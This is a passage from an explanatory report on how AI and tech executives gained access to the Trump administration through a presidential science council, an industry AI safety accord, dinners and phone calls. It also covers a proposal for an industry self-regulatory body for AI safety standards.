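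The accord also marked a change in Trump's approach. On 22 September he had said the government would watch AI companies closely through the Justice Department, but a week later he was encouraging them to write standards together. Nguyen called this an important concession that many people had overlooked. It may not have been Zuckerberg's doing, because Trump was already sympathetic to the companies' case. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* that Trump had treated warnings of AI catastrophe as a hoax and that his administration favored letting the industry set its own guidelines.

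The accord may matter more than anything PCAST writes. Nguyen expected Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organization, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers. If he did let the companies form one, Meta and Nvidia would help write AI safety standards themselves, whereas their leaders on PCAST can only recommend standards to the president, who may ignore them.

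Nguyen warned that nobody would trust six companies to define safety and judge their own work. He noted that the financial body is harder for a few large firms to control because it has thousands of members and a board that includes directors from outside the industry. He proposed that an AI version of it admit hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public interest groups, and let them complain to a government overseer when the companies rejected their advice. Several of these groups are also missing from PCAST.

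### Who was at the White House that day

Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, hosted a lunch for AI executives on the day of the accord. Stanciuc named 11 business guests from a list of 31 expected attendees obtained by Axios. Only three of the 11 were PCAST members: Zuckerberg, Huang and Lisa Su. The others included Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Google's guest was its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not Brin. Sacks was also on the list, but as Trump's former AI adviser.

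Many of the people who were not on PCAST in March attended in September. Sam Altman was at OpenAI's annual conference in San Francisco, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came in his place. The White House therefore seems to have chosen its guests mainly for the companies they run.

Amodei had also had a private dinner with Trump two days before the lunch, even though Anthropic has no seat on the council and he had recently called for more government oversight of AI, a position the administration did not welcome.

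### Phone calls, dinners and foreign trips

Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan about an offer from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department decides which chips Nvidia may export. Huang said Lutnick described him and Nvidia as national treasures and told him to call whenever he needed to reach the president or the administration. Officials were available "every single time I called," Huang said, according to the Revolving Door Project's account.

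The interview took place in December 2025, before Huang joined PCAST. By the time he joined, he had also bargained with Trump over Nvidia's sales to China, accompanied him on state visits to the Middle East and Britain, and attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. Officials' efforts in November 2026 to get Huang his job back suggest that if he exaggerated his own influence in the interview, it was not by much.

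Other members have had access of this kind for years. Catz served on Trump's transition team in 2016, and he considered her for several senior posts during his first term. She was accused of using a private dinner with him to argue against giving Amazon, an Oracle competitor, a $10 billion defense contract. Amazon lost the contract, which the Pentagon later canceled, but this doesn't prove that the dinner had any effect. Brin dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in December 2024, with Pichai also present. Friedberg and Sacks hosted Trump on their podcast in June 2024.

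### How much a seat adds

For the best-known members, a seat on PCAST probably adds little access. Huang could already reach the administration by phone, and Zuckerberg's reported role in the accord began at a state dinner. Their appointments in March may have brought them closer to Trump and made later conversations easier, but Amodei, Musk and Pichai got similar access without a seat. A seat also doesn't guarantee a meeting with the president, since Trump never met with his first-term council.

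PCAST may increase access more for its less famous members than for its most powerful ones. Martinis and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems have no comparable public record of dinners and calls with Trump. The council could introduce them to officials they would otherwise struggle to reach and to the heads of companies that might become their customers.

Direct access also has practical advantages for an executive. A phone call to Lutnick requires no Federal Register notice, vote or fairly balanced membership, and Huang would not have to recuse himself from it. For anyone worried about the industry's influence, the calls and dinners, which rarely leave a public record, therefore deserve at least as much attention as the council.

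Unlike a phone call, a council seat may come with a security clearance, and it lets members put their names to an official report. Such a report can have an effect even when officials reject it, as the forensic science report did. For the present council, the AI risk report is the first known case in which this could matter, because it could give Brin, Zuckerberg and Andreessen a say in how the government describes the dangers of their own companies' models and their competitors'.
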